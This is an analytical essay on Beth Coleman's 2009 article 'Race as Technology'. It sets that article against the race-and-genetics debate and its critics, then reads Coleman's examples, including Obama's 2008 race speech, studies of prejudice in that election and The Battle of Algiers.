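# Beth Coleman's "Race as Technology" and its argument that race is a tool

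## The essay and the dispute about race that it joined

"Race as Technology" is an essay of 2009 by the media scholar Beth Coleman. Coleman asks readers to treat race as something people make and use, as they make and use a hammer or a cane, instead of as an inborn trait. The thing to ask about race is then what it does and who is using it. (The philosopher Falguni Sheth had already described race in similar terms.)

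The essay appeared in Camera Obscura, a journal of feminist film and media studies (volume 24, number 1, issue 70, pages 177 to 207), when Coleman was teaching writing and new media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It closes a special issue, *Race and/as Technology* (2009), whose other articles deal with digital art, the legal right to privacy, the television series 24 and a science fiction story by Ted Chiang. Lynne Joyrich and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun edited the issue, and Chun (2009) wrote the introduction, *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race*. Both the introduction and Coleman's essay respond to a dispute about genes and race that had flared up a few years before, and they are hard to follow without knowing about it.

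### Two views of what a race is

Essentialism is the view that a race has a fixed inner nature that explains what its members are like, so that skin color is evidence of temperament. Chun quotes a good example from Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who sorted humans into varieties in the eighteenth century. His entry for the Asian man lists yellowish skin, black hair, melancholy, stinginess and loose clothing as if they were all the same sort of fact.

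Social construction is the view that people and institutions make racial categories, though the effects of those categories are real. The usual example is the "one-drop" rule in the United States, under which a single black ancestor made a person black. Legislators, courts and neighbours had to apply this rule, since nobody could have discovered it by examining bodies, and a person classed as black could lose a school place or a marriage. Fujimura (2014), in *Clines Without Classes*, reports a consensus in social and historical scholarship that racial categories form through political, social, cultural and psychological processes and should be studied that way.

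In *Saying "Socially Constructed" Is Not Enough*, the anthropologist John Hartigan (2006) wrote for colleagues who taught every year that race is socially constructed. He complained that students tend to hear the phrase as "myth", and that those who believe they can see race with their own eyes then stop listening. His more urgent worry was that geneticists were withdrawing their support for the idea.

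### From UNESCO to the New York Times

That support went back to the years after the Second World War, when UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, set out to fight racism with scientific facts. Eight scholars met in Paris in December 1949 to define race. Maio and Santos (2015), in *Antiracism and the uses of science in the post-World War II*, read the minutes and found no consensus. The sociologist Morris Ginsberg doubted that the group could define race, while the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thought genetics could supply a definition. The statement of July 1950 sounded far more certain than the scholars had been at the meeting. Its best-known line, which Maio and Santos cite from a UNESCO press release, is "Race is less a biological fact than a social myth."

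Physical anthropologists and geneticists objected at once that the statement confused race as a biological fact with race as a social phenomenon, and that nobody had proved the absence of mental differences between races. UNESCO therefore called a second panel in June 1951, this time made up entirely of people from those two fields. UNESCO's booklet *The Race Concept* (1952) contains the panel's text and the criticisms other scientists sent in. The panel found no evidence for "pure" races, no biological reason to forbid intermarriage, and no basis for believing that groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. But it kept the concept of race, calling it a "classificatory device" and saying that most anthropologists agreed on at least three major groups. Coleman cites the booklet in a note as if it recorded a scientific rejection of race, but the panel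 did not go that far.

The number that later critics relied on came twenty years afterwards. Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, took 17 genes, mostly for blood groups, blood proteins and enzymes, and asked how much of the variation in them lies between races. Genes come in alternative versions, and the measure of diversity for each gene was

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th version. H is zero when everybody carries the same version and highest when all versions are equally common. Lewontin calculated it three times for each gene: for the average single population, for the populations of each race pooled together, and for the whole species. The first figure divided by the third gives the share of human diversity that already exists inside a single population. Whatever pooling adds is diversity between groups.

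Suppose a gene has two versions, found in a ratio of 70:30 in one population and 30:70 in another. Each population has a diversity of 0.88. Pooling the populations gives a ratio of 50:50 and a diversity of 1. So 88% of the diversity lies within the populations, even though their ratios look quite different.

For the real genes, Lewontin found that 85.4% of the diversity lay within populations, 8.3% between populations of the same race, and 6.3% between races. The share within populations ranged from 63.6% for the Duffy blood group to 99.7% for a blood protein called Xm. He concluded that racial classification does social harm and has virtually no genetic significance, so nothing justifies continuing it. Winther (2022), in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, found small errors in the calculations for every gene and corrected the split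 to 86%, 7% and 7%, which barely affects the argument. Geneticists still rely on the result, and Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg, in *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*, call it indispensable to descriptions of human genetic variation worldwide.

On 14 March 2005 the New York Times ran an opinion piece by Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, who argued that race was biologically real. The philosopher of biology John Dupré summarizes the case fairly before attacking it in *What Genes Are, and Why There Are No "Genes For Race"* (2008). By his account, Leroi accepted the 85% figure for genes taken one at a time but said that the inference from it was an elementary statistical error. The made-up case shows what he meant. From one copy of that gene, an observer could guess which population a person came from and be right seven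 times in ten. With a hundred independent genes of the same kind, a guess that followed the majority of them would almost never be wrong.

Leroi held that the clusters in real genetic data match races that people have long recognised. *Racialized medical genomics shiny bright and wrong*, a hostile reply on the website of the documentary series *Race: The Power of Illusion*, lists them as European, East Asian, African, Amerindian and Australasian. It also reports his claim that doctors can treat patients better if they take race into account, because different races are prone to different diseases. Medicine was moving in that direction. In June 2005, three months after Leroi's article, the US Food and Drug Administration approved BiDil, a heart drug for African Americans. The next year, Hartigan counted it among more than 35 new treatments that assumed significant biological differences between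 races.

The two sets of figures are compatible, so the dispute was over what a cluster means. Dupré points out that the markers in such tests need not do anything in the body. They are stretches of DNA that help a geneticist find a place in the genome, and a test that uses them to predict what race people call themselves has not found a racial essence. And no gene could explain membership in a category defined by the one-drop rule. Lewontin had written that no one would mistake a Papuan for a South American Indian, but the peoples of the Pacific fill in the distance between them, and any boundary along the way is arbitrary. Leroi's clusters show that ancestry leaves a statistical trace, which falls well short of essentialism. But they do undermine the common inference from "85% within populations" to "there is nothing racial in the genes".

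The historian of science Evelynn Hammonds answered Leroi in "Straw Men and Their Followers", an essay for a Social Science Research Council web forum. Harvard University's *Evelynn M. Hammonds Publications* dates the essay to 2005. Chun places Hammonds among the historians who revealed the biases behind past and present uses of race in science and medicine.

Coleman also takes up an argument by the sociologist Jenny Reardon that is awkward for both sides. Reardon holds that experts who denied race a biological meaning often made it easier for themselves to keep using it. The 1951 text shows how this can happen. Its drafters told the public that calling Germans, Muslims or Jews a race was a serious error, but they reserved the word for the groups that anthropologists classify. In *Race to the Finish*, Reardon (2004) argues more generally that scientific ideas are not neutral weapons against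 racism, because they involve decisions about who may define race and for what ends.

### Chun's move from "what" to "how"

Humanities scholars who criticized the idea of race had still relied on the science. Chun's example is the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr., who in 1986 called race a trope, or figure of speech, and supported this by saying that biological criteria work for sex but fail for race. If race is careless language, then more careful language and truer portrayals ought to weaken racism. This attractive argument depends on biologists continuing to report no biological basis for race. When some reported otherwise, the scholars who had relied on them had little other support for their position. Hartigan recalls that after Leroi's article, a colleague who had taught for years that race is socially constructed asked what to tell students now.

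The position was also awkward because scholars of media and culture had long argued that nobody can cleanly separate true science from ideological science, yet their case against race depended on that separation.

The 1951 panel wrote that equality of opportunity and equality in law, as ethical principles, do not depend on people being equal in endowment. A critic who started from that principle could have read Leroi with interest and without alarm.

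Scholars responded to the genomics dispute in different ways. Gates himself took up DNA tracing to write a fuller African American history. The sociologist Paul Gilroy argued that race in its new genetic form is invisible, so it can no longer be used to sort people by their skin, and that this was a chance to drop the idea of race altogether. Chun instead turns from the "what" of race to the "how", "from knowing race to doing race", and Coleman takes the same approach.

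Chun stresses that "race as technology" is a simile, which compares race to technology without claiming that they are identical. Accepting it only requires believing that the questions people ask about tools are good ones to ask about race. She adds that race itself works by comparison, since it sorts people into those who are alike and those who are not. The drawback of using a simile is that no experiment could refute it, so the only test is whether it brings out things that the older debate missed.

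For Chun, treating race as a technology first shows how race links visible marks to invisible traits. Skin colour matters to a racist because it supposedly reveals something about intelligence or character. Under American slavery, dark skin became a sign of supposed natural fitness for slavery, and the explanation left out the violence that kept people enslaved. The link is loose because observers see only the outward mark and can change their account of the inner trait whenever it stops suiting them. This helps explain why racism survived the shift from biology to culture. People who no longer spoke of inferior blood could speak of inferior cultures, and the divisions stayed much the same.

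Coleman's best example is segregation on trains, which she takes from the historian Grace Elizabeth Hale. Emancipation had broken the equation of "black" with "slave", and whites in the American South who wanted to preserve the racial distinction needed another way to mark it. The railways made this harder. In the first-class carriages of the late nineteenth century, middle-class black passengers sat among whites, and their good clothes and manners were visible alongside the whites' own signs of status. Many whites could hardly imagine a black person who was not poor and uneducated. Poor whites also travelled in full sight of the rising white middle class. Dress and manners no longer reliably distinguished white passengers from black ones.

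Segregation dealt with the confusion by putting black and white passengers in separate carriages, so that people could tell a passenger's race from their seat when they could not tell it from their clothes. Chun calls segregation a racial technology because it produced a sharp difference where there may have been none to record. It is easy to say who wanted segregation, what it was for and what it did to the people subjected to it, and the answers don't depend on whether Lewontin or Leroi is right about genes. Population geneticists define a race as a "breeding population" with certain gene frequencies, and Chun notes that laws on segregation and intermarriage helped to decide who had children with whom. Some of what geneticists measure may therefore be a result of those laws.

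This leads Chun from ontology to ethics. She wants people to ask what relations race sets up between them instead of what race is. She is not quite consistent about whether the new question supplements the debate over the reality of race, as she suggests early in the introduction, or replaces it, as she suggests by the end. The first position is easier to defend. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe BiDil still has to know whether the race on a patient's chart predicts anything about the patient's heart, and the doctor can't learn that from an account of what racial categories have done to people.

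Chun admits it is close to obvious that race has served as a tool of subjugation, and the railway carriages are an example. She also suggests, much less obviously, that the best way to fight racism may be to make race do different things instead of denying that it exists. Hale's account of the passengers doesn't support that suggestion, because the people with the power to rearrange the carriages were the ones who benefited from the arrangement. Coleman's essay tries to answer whether anyone else can use race as a tool.

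## How the essay turns race from a trait into a tool

To argue that other people can use race, Coleman begins with the Greek word techné (art or craft), which she takes to mean a reproducible skill in handling tools. Carpenters have techné when they can make a second chair as good as the first and an apprentice can learn to do the same. Coleman says the result depends on "the maker, not the tools". If race is a tool in this sense, the harm comes from the people who have used it, not from race itself, and other people could learn to use it differently.

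Coleman assumes that tools do not favour some results over others, which many scholars of technology deny. She also assumes that a person with the skill to use the tool can get hold of it. But skill in dress and manners did not keep black passengers in the first-class carriages of the American South, because other people decided who sat where.

### Judging race without asking whether it exists

People cannot use race as a tool while they see it as a fact about bodies. Coleman therefore wants to "denature" race, which means detaching it from its history as a supposed biological fact, and she borrows a method from Immanuel Kant's theory of beauty. In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from his *Critique of Judgement* of 1790, Kant imagines that someone asks him whether a palace is beautiful. He could reply that he dislikes things built only for people to stare at, complain like Rousseau that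 the great waste the people's sweat on luxuries, or say that on a desert island he would not wish for a palace if he had a comfortable hut. None of these replies answers the question, because they are about whether the palace is useful or ought to exist. A judgement of taste is disinterested, meaning that the person making it is indifferent to whether the thing exists and attends only to whether contemplating it pleases.

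A reader who takes this attitude can study how race works and leave aside whether it exists in the genes, which has an obvious appeal for someone writing after the genomics dispute.

Coleman notices that Kant's list of wrong answers includes an Iroquois chief who liked nothing in Paris better than the cook-shops. She reads this as treating racial difference as a lack, with the chief as the man who cannot make a judgement of taste. Her reading holds up, although Rousseau's place on the same list counts against it slightly, since his answer misses the point just as badly. Kant gives Rousseau a political argument but the chief only an appetite, and he writes a little later that nobody can tell who has taste until people have satisfied their hunger. Her reading also means that she is borrowing a neutral standpoint from a writer who did not keep to it himself.

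Coleman faces a larger difficulty when she moves from aesthetic to ethical judgement, because Kant keeps the two apart. Kant argues that to will something is to care that it exists, so the moral good carries "the highest interest". Only taste is disinterested, and a person can show good taste in matters of duty without yet having a moral attitude. Coleman can still use disinterest as preparation, to break the habit of seeing race as natural. But a reader has to give it up before judging what race does to people, so it cannot be the basis of her ethics.

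### McCoy's lubricator

Coleman redefines race from a trait to a "levered mechanism", a working part of a social system that people can move one way or another. She illustrates this with Elijah McCoy, a nineteenth-century black engineer whose parents had escaped from slavery. Steam locomotives had to stop regularly for oiling, a job McCoy did on a Michigan railway. In 1872 he patented a lubricator that fed oil to a steam engine while it ran.

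The lubricator added nothing to the engine's power, and few passengers would have known it was there, but it kept the train moving. Race worked similarly under slavery and segregation. Employers and officials did not have to keep arguing about who would do the worst jobs or stand at the back, because everyone already knew from people's skin colour. The comparison treats race as one part of a system that many people operate, which explains more than treating it as a weapon used by a single bigot.

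McCoy's device for oiling engines illustrates how race keeps a system going, but it does not quite show how race can work as a lever. Oil helps an engine run in whatever direction the driver has chosen, while a lever can change that direction. Coleman still needs to show that people who don't control the system can use race to reverse its direction.

McCoy himself matters as much as his invention because of a history Coleman takes from Michael Adas. In *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), Adas describes how Europeans came to rank other peoples by their machines. Early travellers had cared more about religion, but by the nineteenth century colonial writers were treating a lack of steam engines as evidence of inferior minds. They ranked Africans and their descendants near the bottom, and McCoy was a counterexample to this ranking. Adas also shows that Europeans linked race and technology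 long before Coleman compared them. Coleman reverses their practice of judging a race by its tools and treats race itself as a tool.

### The hammer and the cane

Coleman draws on three writers who deny that tools are external to people, in answer to the obvious objection that race is not external in the way tools are. The French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan argued that walking upright freed the hands for tools and the mouth for speech, so the human body and its equipment developed together. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who built on Leroi-Gourhan's work, held, in Chun's summary, that humans and technology evolve together. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan called media extensions of man. If they are right, there was never a natural human being who existed before tools, and calling race a technology does not make it peripheral to anyone's life.

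Coleman's model for such a tool is the blind man's cane described by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, Bateson (1970) asked whether the blind man begins at the handle of the cane, at his skin, halfway up the cane, or at its tip, and called these "nonsense questions". The cane is a pathway along which differences travel, and explaining how the man gets along the street requires the whole loop of street, cane and man. Bateson's rule is to draw the boundary of a system so that it never cuts a pathway the explanation needs.

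Coleman holds that race works this way too. She writes that it "adds functionality to the subject, helps form location, and provides information", a phrase that later critics quote. A person who knows how strangers will classify him can use that knowledge to tell which shops will serve him and which streets to avoid after dark, much as the blind man uses the taps of his stick to find his way.

But the cane and the hammer are different kinds of tool. A carpenter who puts down a hammer is still the same carpenter, while Coleman's cane is a prosthesis, a tool that works as part of the person. If race is like the hammer, people can decide what to do with it and "the maker, not the tools" makes sense, but race then looks much more optional than it is. The cane is closer to how race enters a person's life, but that comparison leaves no maker who stands apart from the tool and chooses how to use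 it.

Bateson would have drawn a less sharp line between a hammer and a blind man's stick. He describes a man felling a tree with an axe as the same kind of circuit as the blind man with his stick, since each stroke depends on what the man sees of the last cut. A hammer in use would also qualify. The stick is not always part of the blind man, either. If we want to explain how he eats his lunch, the stick is irrelevant. What counts as part of a person therefore depends on what we want to explain. Race could remain relevant even at lunch, because in a segregated town nobody could have explained where a black man ate without mentioning his race. He could put down a hammer or a cane, but other people decided when his race was relevant.

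Coleman and Bateson also differ over agency, which for Coleman means a person's presence, will and freedom of movement within systems of power. She wants the cane to increase agency, whereas Bateson thought his theory reduced the scope of the conscious self. He admitted that when he cut down a tree, he still believed "Gregory Bateson" was cutting it down, a habit he considered a mistake. Coleman can take from him the idea that a person extends beyond the skin, but not the idea that the person controls what lies beyond it.

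### A gene for intelligence

After describing race as something people use, Coleman moves the question from science to ethics. She imagines that scientists find a gene for intelligence and that it occurs mostly in Nordic peoples, and she answers that this should change "nothing" ethically.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one Nordic person in five carries the gene and hardly anybody else does. The discovery would be real, and many people would call it a racial difference, yet an employer who assumed that every Nordic applicant was a carrier would be wrong four times out of five. Coleman's answer does not depend on those odds. It would hold even if every Nordic person had the gene, because people do not earn a fair trial or a vote by being clever.

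A critic of racism who accepts that genetic differences have no bearing on people's rights no longer depends on what geneticists report. But this leaves the biological claim unrefuted, and people can use it without denying anyone's rights. Someone might grant that all children deserve equal treatment and then say that a gene explains why Nordic children fill the best schools, so there is no injustice to correct. That is a claim about causes, so answering it takes evidence about schools, incomes and the gene.

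The answer rests on a principle of equal moral worth, not on the comparison with tools, and the UNESCO panel of 1951 had stated that principle without any theory of technology. A person who agreed that race is a tool but rejected equal worth could ask how to benefit from the discovery. Coleman's earlier steps do add further questions to ask about such a gene: who is publicizing it, what they want to do with it, and to whom. These questions would matter whether the finding was true or false, and geneticists can't answer them in a laboratory.

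### A prosthesis or an industry

The most detailed criticism of the cane comes from the literary scholar Holly Jones and the philosopher Nicholaos Jones, in "Race as Technology: From Posthuman Cyborg to Human Industry" (2017), published in the Brazilian journal *Ilha do Desterro*. They first give the prosthesis some credit. They compare it with a more radical image, the cyborg, in which organism and machine are so fused that neither can exist as it is without the other. Their example is Neil Harbisson, who was born seeing only black and white and wears a device that turns colours into sounds. The device has altered his neural pathways.

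Race is more like a prosthesis, which can come off and leave the body as it was, than like Harbisson's device, because a person can change race without changing biologically. Silk, the hero of Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain*, grows up in a black family and passes as a white Jew without any change to his body. Similarly, a man who counts as black in New Orleans may count as white in Brazil, though his biology is the same in both places.

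Jones and Jones object that comparing race to an artificial leg blames the wrong people. An amputee is responsible for the harm she does with her artificial leg and for the risks she takes by wearing it. By analogy, members of an oppressed race would be responsible for the harms that come with their classification, a result Jones and Jones call "morally unacceptable and politically naïve".

They also think it explains too little. A prosthesis hurts its wearer when it is defective or when the wearer misuses it. Apartheid harmed black South Africans even though their race was not defective and they had not misused it. People also choose prostheses that help them and avoid those that hurt. If races were prostheses, members of oppressed races should be exchanging theirs all the time, but passing is rare. Very few people can take off their race when they like, as most can with a prosthesis.

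They instead treat racial hierarchy as the product of an industry, meaning a community whose members divide and coordinate their labour to supply something on a large scale. Using cars as their model, they separate the "grounds" of a technology, which create and sustain it, from the "conditions" under which it has its effects.

| | Cars | Racial hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds: technicians | Engineers, machinists, salespeople | Hate groups, politicians, media personalities, police officers |
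| Grounds: raw materials | Steel, rubber | Human bodies |
| Grounds: coordinating institutions | Assembly lines | Laws, racial profiling policies, segregated markets |
| Conditions: infrastructure for use | Roads, petrol stations | Racial fears, knowledge of stereotypes |
| Conditions: social institutions | Traffic laws and conventions | Segregation laws, housing policies, stop-and-frisk |

Separating grounds from conditions distinguishes two cases that both look like a change of prosthesis. When Silk passes, the grounds that make him black stay in place, but he lives under the conditions of a white man. The traveller to Brazil leaves the grounds behind, because American laws and police practices do not operate there. The distinction also leads to practical advice, which is to study the grounds to learn where race comes from and work on the conditions to reduce the damage.

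A later chapter, *Race, Technology, and Posthumanism* (Jones and Jones, 2020), illustrates what the technicians do with an imagined small town in Alabama where most people oppose using local taxes for private school vouchers. After a sock company opens a third shift and Catholic families arrive from Florida to work there, a slim majority wants vouchers. The leaders of the school board respond by persuading the locals that Floridians are irrational and dangerous and can never become Alabamians. The example clearly shows how officials might manufacture an outsider group to win a vote, but it stretches the word "race" a long way, since almost any group that its neighbours despise would qualify.

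Coleman's essay contains replies to most of the objections raised in 2017. The objection about responsibility works only if the wearer made or chose the prosthesis. A patient is not responsible for the faults of a leg that somebody else built and fitted, and in Coleman's account of techné the results depend on the maker. Her levered mechanism can account for apartheid because it is part of a system that other people may be running. The objection that people can remove a prosthesis at will applies to the hammer, but she chose the cane because it works as part of the person.

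Coleman has to switch metaphors to give these replies. If the legislators who built apartheid made race as their tool, it is hard to see how race is also a prosthesis for the people they classified. Bateson could help her, because his system includes the street as well as the man, and with the street come its laws and police. But as she includes more of the street, the outcome depends less on the skill of the person walking down it.

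Jones and Jones admit that they have "no decisive objection" to the prosthetic view. In their own industrial account of race, the technicians are people who produce and sustain racial hierarchy, and the people they classify are its raw material. The account doesn't include anyone who uses race against those who control production. Jones and Jones say that their theory could make room for Coleman's claim that race extends people's capacity to act, but they leave that for another occasion.

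### Bodies as other people's tools

The communication scholar Armond Towns starts from the same phrase of McLuhan's as Coleman but reaches a much bleaker conclusion. "Toward a Black Media Philosophy" (2020) combines McLuhan with the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon and argues that Black bodies functioned as media, as extensions of Western man. In Bateson's example, Black people would be the stick rather than the person walking with it. Western man thought himself civilized because of the violence he inflicted on them. Gregory (2024) quotes Towns's formula in *On Black Media Philosophy, by Armond R. Towns*: "The Negro's media function is to act as Western bourgeois man's self-measure."

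This bears on Coleman's claim that tools are part of being human, because slaveholders' tools included people. Towns also finds a colonial source for the theory she borrows from McLuhan. In a 1955 report on the Kenyan revolt against British rule, the British psychiatrist J. C. Carothers claimed that Kenyans were still "tribal", while the alphabet and the printing press had lifted Europeans out of that state. McLuhan adopted this scheme and added a "retribal" stage for the age of television. His theory therefore contains the ranking of peoples by their machines that Coleman knows from Adas. Towns still uses McLuhan because he wants to study how media change people's conceptions of themselves as well as how they represent people. Coleman could defend her use of McLuhan in the same way.

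Driscoll (2022), in *Introduction to No Template*, reports that John Landreville makes a similar criticism of Coleman by name. Landreville argues that the hope that becoming technological could free anyone overlooks how violently others had already turned Black bodies into instruments. Driscoll notes that Coleman does address this problem by pointing to the speed with which black culture changes its signs, but Landreville finds that solution too smooth.

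Towns insists that Black people always fought against being used in this way, and one of his cases comes close to what Coleman has in mind. As Gregory recounts it, people escaping slavery on the Underground Railroad found their way by the North Star, by arrangements of sticks and rocks, and by songs with routes hidden in the words. They could sing the directions openly because their enslavers did not believe slaves could communicate this way. The runaways used the enslavers' own idea of race as cover to escape, though slavery continued for everyone who stayed behind.

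## The essay's examples: Obama, The Battle of Algiers and James Snead

Coleman's examples of people turning race to their advantage come from an Obama campaign speech, a scene in *The Battle of Algiers*, and James Snead's theory of repetition in music.

### Obama in Philadelphia

In March 2008, while Barack Obama was running against Hillary Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination, television channels kept replaying clips of sermons by Jeremiah Wright, the pastor of his church in Chicago. NPR reported, in its introduction to a transcript of Obama's reply, that Wright had accused the United States of bringing on the 11 September 2001 attacks by spreading terrorism. The clips gave white voters who knew little about Obama a reason to see him as a follower of an angry man.

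Obama answered on 18 March in *A More Perfect Union* (Obama, 2008), a speech titled after the opening of the Constitution. He argued that the founders had left the document unfinished, since they let the slave trade continue for at least twenty more years, and that later generations had to narrow the gap between its promises and people's lives. The union may never be perfect, he said, but "it can always be perfected". He therefore faulted Wright for speaking as if the country could not change, not for speaking about racism.

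Obama offered his own life as proof. His father came from Kenya and his mother from Kansas, and his wife is descended from slaves and slave owners. He said that his story would not have been possible in any other country. He condemned Wright's remarks but said he could no more disown Wright than he could disown the white grandmother who helped raise him and who once confessed that she was afraid of black men in the street. Because he had black and white relatives, he could explain black anger to white listeners and white resentment to black listeners.

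Coleman says that race became a lever in Obama's hands instead of "a contraption by which he was framed". Broadcasters and rival campaigners had been deciding what his colour meant. In the speech, he instead used his ancestry to claim that he could speak for the whole country. He was running for election, so using race this way could work only if voters accepted the claim.

Obama's method fits poorly with Coleman's wish to denature race. He said that his story had "seared into my genetic makeup" the idea that the nation is more than the sum of its parts. This is a figure of speech, but it appeals to an audience that takes descent seriously, and his ancestry would have proved nothing if nobody had thought ancestors mattered.

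Coleman also makes the speech sound more sweeping than it was. She quotes "write their own destiny" as its conclusion and inserts "[the American people]" as the subject. Obama was saying that black parents should teach their children to believe they can write their own destiny, even though they may face discrimination. The passage also asks black fathers to do more, and he called the idea behind it conservative. He ended the speech with a story about a young white campaign worker and an elderly black man who said he had come because of her, and added that such a moment "is not enough". He also denied ever thinking that a single candidate could take the country past its racial divisions.

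Coleman doubts whether the episode showed progress or only a skilled use of power. The political theorist Joy James is harsher. In *'Campaigns against "Blackness"'*, she argues that the new black candidates succeeded partly by deflecting old images of black people as criminal and uncivil. A candidate who does this leaves other people to live with those images. The speech partly fits her description, since Obama set himself apart from Wright's "incendiary language", but he also spent several minutes explaining where the anger came from. He held that position only until the end of April, when Wright repeated his views in public and Obama broke with him the next day.

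### Prejudice and votes in 2008

In her reading, Coleman claims that Americans were prejudging people by race less than before. This could mean that prejudice had stopped deciding votes or that prejudice had declined, and researchers have since looked at both.

According to the National Constitution Center, most early commentators thought the speech had defused the Wright affair and raised Obama's standing. Good Authority's *Why Obama Won (the Primary)* (2010) summarizes a study of how voters responded by the political scientists Simon Jackman and Lynn Vavreck, who used four interviews with the same voters between December 2007 and September 2008. Attitudes to race predicted movement towards or away from Obama better than anything else they measured. Among his early supporters, people with average levels of racial resentment (a survey scale for the belief that black Americans ask for more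 than they deserve) were roughly 20 points less likely to stay with him if they voted after 21 March, three days after the speech, than if they voted before. The interviews were too far apart to separate the speech's effect from that of Wright's sermons or of Clinton's later remark about Obama's weakness among "white Americans". The speech may therefore have limited Obama's losses, but race still mattered to voters. UC Irvine's *My president was black* (2016) quotes a similar finding by Michael Tesler and David Sears, that nothing else came close to dividing Democratic primary voters as strongly as their feelings about African Americans.

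The general election showed the same pattern. In *Implicit and explicit prejudice in the 2008 American presidential election*, Payne, Krosnick and colleagues (2009) surveyed three nationally representative samples of 1,056, 1,933 and 1,424 adults, and asked them after the election how they had voted. To measure prejudice that people would not admit to, the researchers flashed a black or a white man's face for 75 milliseconds, then showed a Chinese character and asked whether it was pleasant. In the first sample, people called 64% of the characters pleasant when they followed a white face and 55% when they followed a black one.

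People with more open prejudice were more likely to vote for Obama's Republican opponent, John McCain, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology, income and education. Among people with equal open prejudice, those with more hidden prejudice were less likely to vote for Obama but no more likely to vote for McCain, so some of them apparently stayed at home or voted for a third party. Payne and colleagues conclude that Obama won despite the "continuing presence" of prejudice.

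Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, estimated how many votes Obama lost to racial prejudice in 2008. He used Google data rather than surveys, measuring how often people in 196 media markets searched for a racial slur between 2004 and 2007, before Obama's candidacy could affect the searches. The more common the searches were in an area, the worse Obama did there compared with John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004. The same areas did not turn against Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that Obama lost 4.2 percentage points of the national vote to prejudice and gained about one point at most from extra support among black voters. The estimate of the loss assumes that the most tolerant areas were free of prejudice, and it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as estimates from surveys. Obama still won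 about 53% of the vote. He lost among white voters with 43%, but Parker (2016), in *Race and Politics in the Age of Obama*, points out that only two Democrats had done better with them since 1964.

Coleman's claim is better supported if she means that prejudice itself declined. The communication researcher Seth Goldman interviewed the same white Americans three times during the campaign and asked them to rate whites and blacks, at separate points in the survey, on how hardworking, intelligent and trustworthy they were. In late summer 2008, 56% rated whites more favourably. Goldman reports in *The "Obama Effect" on White Racial Prejudice* that this bias shrank at least five times as fast between July 2008 and January 2009 as it had over the previous two decades, and that it shrank most among conservatives and McCain voters. His journal article, *Effects of the 2008 Obama Presidential Campaign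 on White Racial Prejudice*, attributes the change to the many images of Obama and his family that contradicted racial stereotypes. If so, seeing Obama repeatedly mattered more than anything he argued in Philadelphia.

The effect was small and did not last. Schmidt and Axt (2016), in *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward African Americans and Barack Obama*, put it at 0.14 standard deviations, about a seventh of the typical spread between people. When Goldman and a colleague surveyed some of the same people again in October 2010, prejudice was back at its pre-campaign level, except among those watching more political television. An earlier study by Schmidt and Brian Nosek found no meaningful change among more than 400,000 visitors to a research website between September 2006 and May 2009. Schmidt and Axt found none among a further 2.2 million between 2009 and 2015. Those visitors chose to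 take part and were different people each day. Goldman's smaller panel is therefore better evidence for a brief dip in 2008, but neither source supports a lasting decline.

Other people could also use Obama's success for their own purposes. Parker describes research in which some white people who believed that black people belonged below them voted for him, possibly because a black president would help them claim that racism was over. He also cites an experiment in which reminders of Obama increased resentment of black people, as though those who had not done as well must not have tried. Obama could use his life as proof that the country can change, but he could not stop others from using it to claim that the change was complete.

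### Three women at a checkpoint

Coleman's second example comes from *The Battle of Algiers* (1966), in which the Italian director Gillo Pontecorvo reconstructs the fight between the French army and the National Liberation Front (FLN), the Algerian independence movement. Yacef Saadi, who had run the FLN's bombing network in Algiers, co-produced the film and plays a character based on himself.

In The Battle of Algiers, three Algerian women sit in front of mirrors, take off their veils, change their hair and put on make-up and Western dresses. Soldiers at the checkpoints around the Casbah, the old Algerian quarter, stop and search other people but let the women through, and one soldier flirts. The women then plant bombs in the European part of the city.

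Coleman calls what the women do "passing as passing", where most viewers would say that they pass as French. In her reading, the soldiers take the women for Algerians dressed up as Frenchwomen, so the women succeed because they look colonized. By giving up the veil, they pretend to have accepted French rule, and a soldier has little reason to fear someone who apparently wants to be like him.

Frantz Fanon, who worked for the FLN, gives Coleman's reading some support. In "Algeria Unveiled" (1959) he described how French officials campaigned against the veil and counted every woman who abandoned it as a victory. An unveiled Algerian at a checkpoint would have looked like evidence that the policy was working. But Zohra Drif, a law student who planted one of the real bombs, recalls in her memoir *Inside the Battle of Algiers* that people could take her for a European. A soldier who made that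 mistake didn't see her as a colonized woman at all, so she was passing in the ordinary sense. The comparison with a tool works in either case, because the women exploited the soldiers' habit of judging loyalty by clothes and faces.

The targets are civilians, and before the explosions the camera moves slowly over the customers, among them a small child eating ice cream. The real attacks took place on 30 September 1956. Bombs in the Milk Bar and the Cafeteria killed three people and injured dozens, including children. A third bomb, at the Air France office, failed to go off. The FLN presented the attacks as retaliation for a bomb that French extremists had planted in the Casbah that August, which killed dozens of Algerians.

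This is a serious problem for an essay meant to move race from science to ethics. Coleman measures success by agency, and the women do gain it in her sense, since they go where they choose and act on their own decisions. But by that measure, a woman who crosses a checkpoint to visit a doctor is no different from one who crosses it to blow up a milk bar. The bombers also sorted people by race, choosing those cafés because Europeans went there. Some people defend the attacks as part of a war against a violent occupation, while others hold that nothing could justify them. Both sides need a principle about whom one may kill and why, and comparing race to a tool doesn't provide one. Coleman's answer about the imaginary gene for intelligence rested on the equal worth of all people, a principle that would also apply to the customers in the Milk Bar.

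Coleman admits that the women's gains are temporary, and the history of the war supports her. In January 1957 the authorities gave police powers in Algiers to General Jacques Massu's paratroopers. On 28 January the FLN began an eight-day general strike, timed for a debate on Algeria at the United Nations. Alistair Horne's history of the war, *A Savage War of Peace* (1977), describes how soldiers broke the strike within days by forcing shops open and taking people to work. By October they had also destroyed the bombing network, using torture.

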